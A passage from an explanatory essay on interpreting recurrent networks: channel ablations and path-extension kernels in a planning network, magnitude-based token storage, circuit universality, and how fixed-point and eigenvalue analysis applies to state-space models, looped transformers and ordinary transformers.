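To test the channels' role in memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel's old value before each update but let the network recompute it from the current board and the remaining channels. This removed what the channel had carried over and left its immediate response mostly intact. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

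The weights between the path channels explain how the plan grows. Some kernels (small grids of weights) extend a path square by square forwards from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along the path, erasing the path's last few steps and letting an alternative form. A fixed-point search might find the finished plan as a stable state, but it wouldn't identify these kernels.

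One experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues also needs a dynamical explanation. They trained the network on 10-by-10 boards, but it could solve a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the path-extension kernels by 1.4, because longer paths became stable. As a simplified example, suppose each square on a path receives 0.8 times the activation of the one before it. After 20 squares, only about 1% is left. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the activation instead grows along the path until the units saturate. Taufeeque and colleagues used circuit analysis to identify which weights to change, and a stability analysis could predict how much to change them.

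This network's channels could be interpreted one by one, but the sentiment LSTM's unit traces could not. This may be partly because each channel performs the same function at every square, which makes its activity easy to compare with the board. A circuit analysis of the sentiment network would first require finding suitable directions, and the slow mode and the modifier plane are obvious candidates.

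### Information stored in size

Recurrent networks can distinguish stored items by magnitude instead of giving each its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, using the same directions for all positions.

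Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The digits 3, 1 and 4 fit into the single number 3.14, but multiplying that number by a fixed weight does not extract the second digit. One has to identify the 3, subtract it and multiply the rest by ten. If a vector $e(x)$ stands for token $x$, a state could be $e(x_1) + 0.1\,e(x_2) + 0.01\,e(x_3)$. Removing the direction that represents a token at the second position would also damage the information about the first and third.

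Csordás and colleagues had to learn the scaling factor for each position to read and change individual tokens. The result is a counterexample to the claim that networks use only directions, but it does not show that directions are rare, because larger networks did have linear representations.

Linearization could describe how such a scale arises, since a mode that shrinks at every step gives inputs from different times different sizes. But separating the layers is a nonlinear operation that a single linear approximation can't capture. Looking only at fixed points might also be misleading, because the network can use information in a quickly shrinking mode as long as it is still large enough to read.

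### Universality among circuits

As with dynamics, the circuits that different networks learn look less universal when they are compared in more detail. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, with examples such as curve detectors in several image classifiers. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested this on small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. They found a common family of solutions, but the particular circuits from that family varied between networks. Similarly, Langdon and Engel's 200 networks fell into three clusters with different connection strengths, but all of them inhibited the irrelevant input. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* applies their method to networks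 with different activation functions, a difference that also separated the fixed-point graphs of the integration networks.

### State-space models, looped transformers and ordinary transformers

The fixed-point method needs a state and an update rule that the network applies repeatedly. Some recent language models have both. In a state-space model, each layer updates its state with a linear equation:

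$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

In a linear recurrent layer, the recurrent Jacobian is the matrix $A$ at every state, so a researcher can read the time constants from the parameters without searching for fixed points. Linearizing the layer also introduces no error. The network as a whole is still nonlinear because nonlinear functions connect its layers.

In selective state-space models such as Mamba, the current token affects how fast the state decays. In a simplified form, one component of the state follows $h_t = e^{-\Delta_t} h_{t-1} + b_t$, where the layer computes $\Delta_t$ and $b_t$ from its input. If $\Delta_t$ is 0.001 at every token, the time constant is 1,000 tokens. A single token with $\Delta_t = 2$ would reduce the stored value to 14% of its previous size. The memory time therefore depends on the text as well as the network, and a time constant measured with no input could be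 far off.

Eigenvalues also limit what such a layer can compute. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A layer can do this with a single number that it multiplies by −1 at every 1. Models that allow only eigenvalues between 0 and 1 can't make this sign change, and they fail on long sequences. Analyzing the dynamics therefore identifies a limitation that a list of features wouldn't explain.

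Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. The text stays the same during these repetitions, so it provides a natural constant input for the fixed-point search. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters and plotted how its states changed. For many tokens the state converged to a fixed point, while for others it orbited or drifted steadily in one direction.

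In such a model, an eigenvalue measures how quickly the computation settles rather than how long the model remembers a word. A small eigenvalue would be a fault in a sentiment integrator, but it could be useful here because the computation would need few repetitions to settle. As in the Continuous Thought Machine, convergence alone doesn't prove that the fixed point contains the answer.

The method fits ordinary transformers least well. Each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so the layers don't repeat a single update rule. The same computation does repeat from token to token, but the model keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens, so it has no hidden state of fixed size that could stay at $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$. One can still measure how a word's influence changes with distance, as Tigges and colleagues did with their irrelevant text, but the result depends on which earlier tokens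 the attention heads attend to. For these models, it is more natural to look for directions and the heads that read them.
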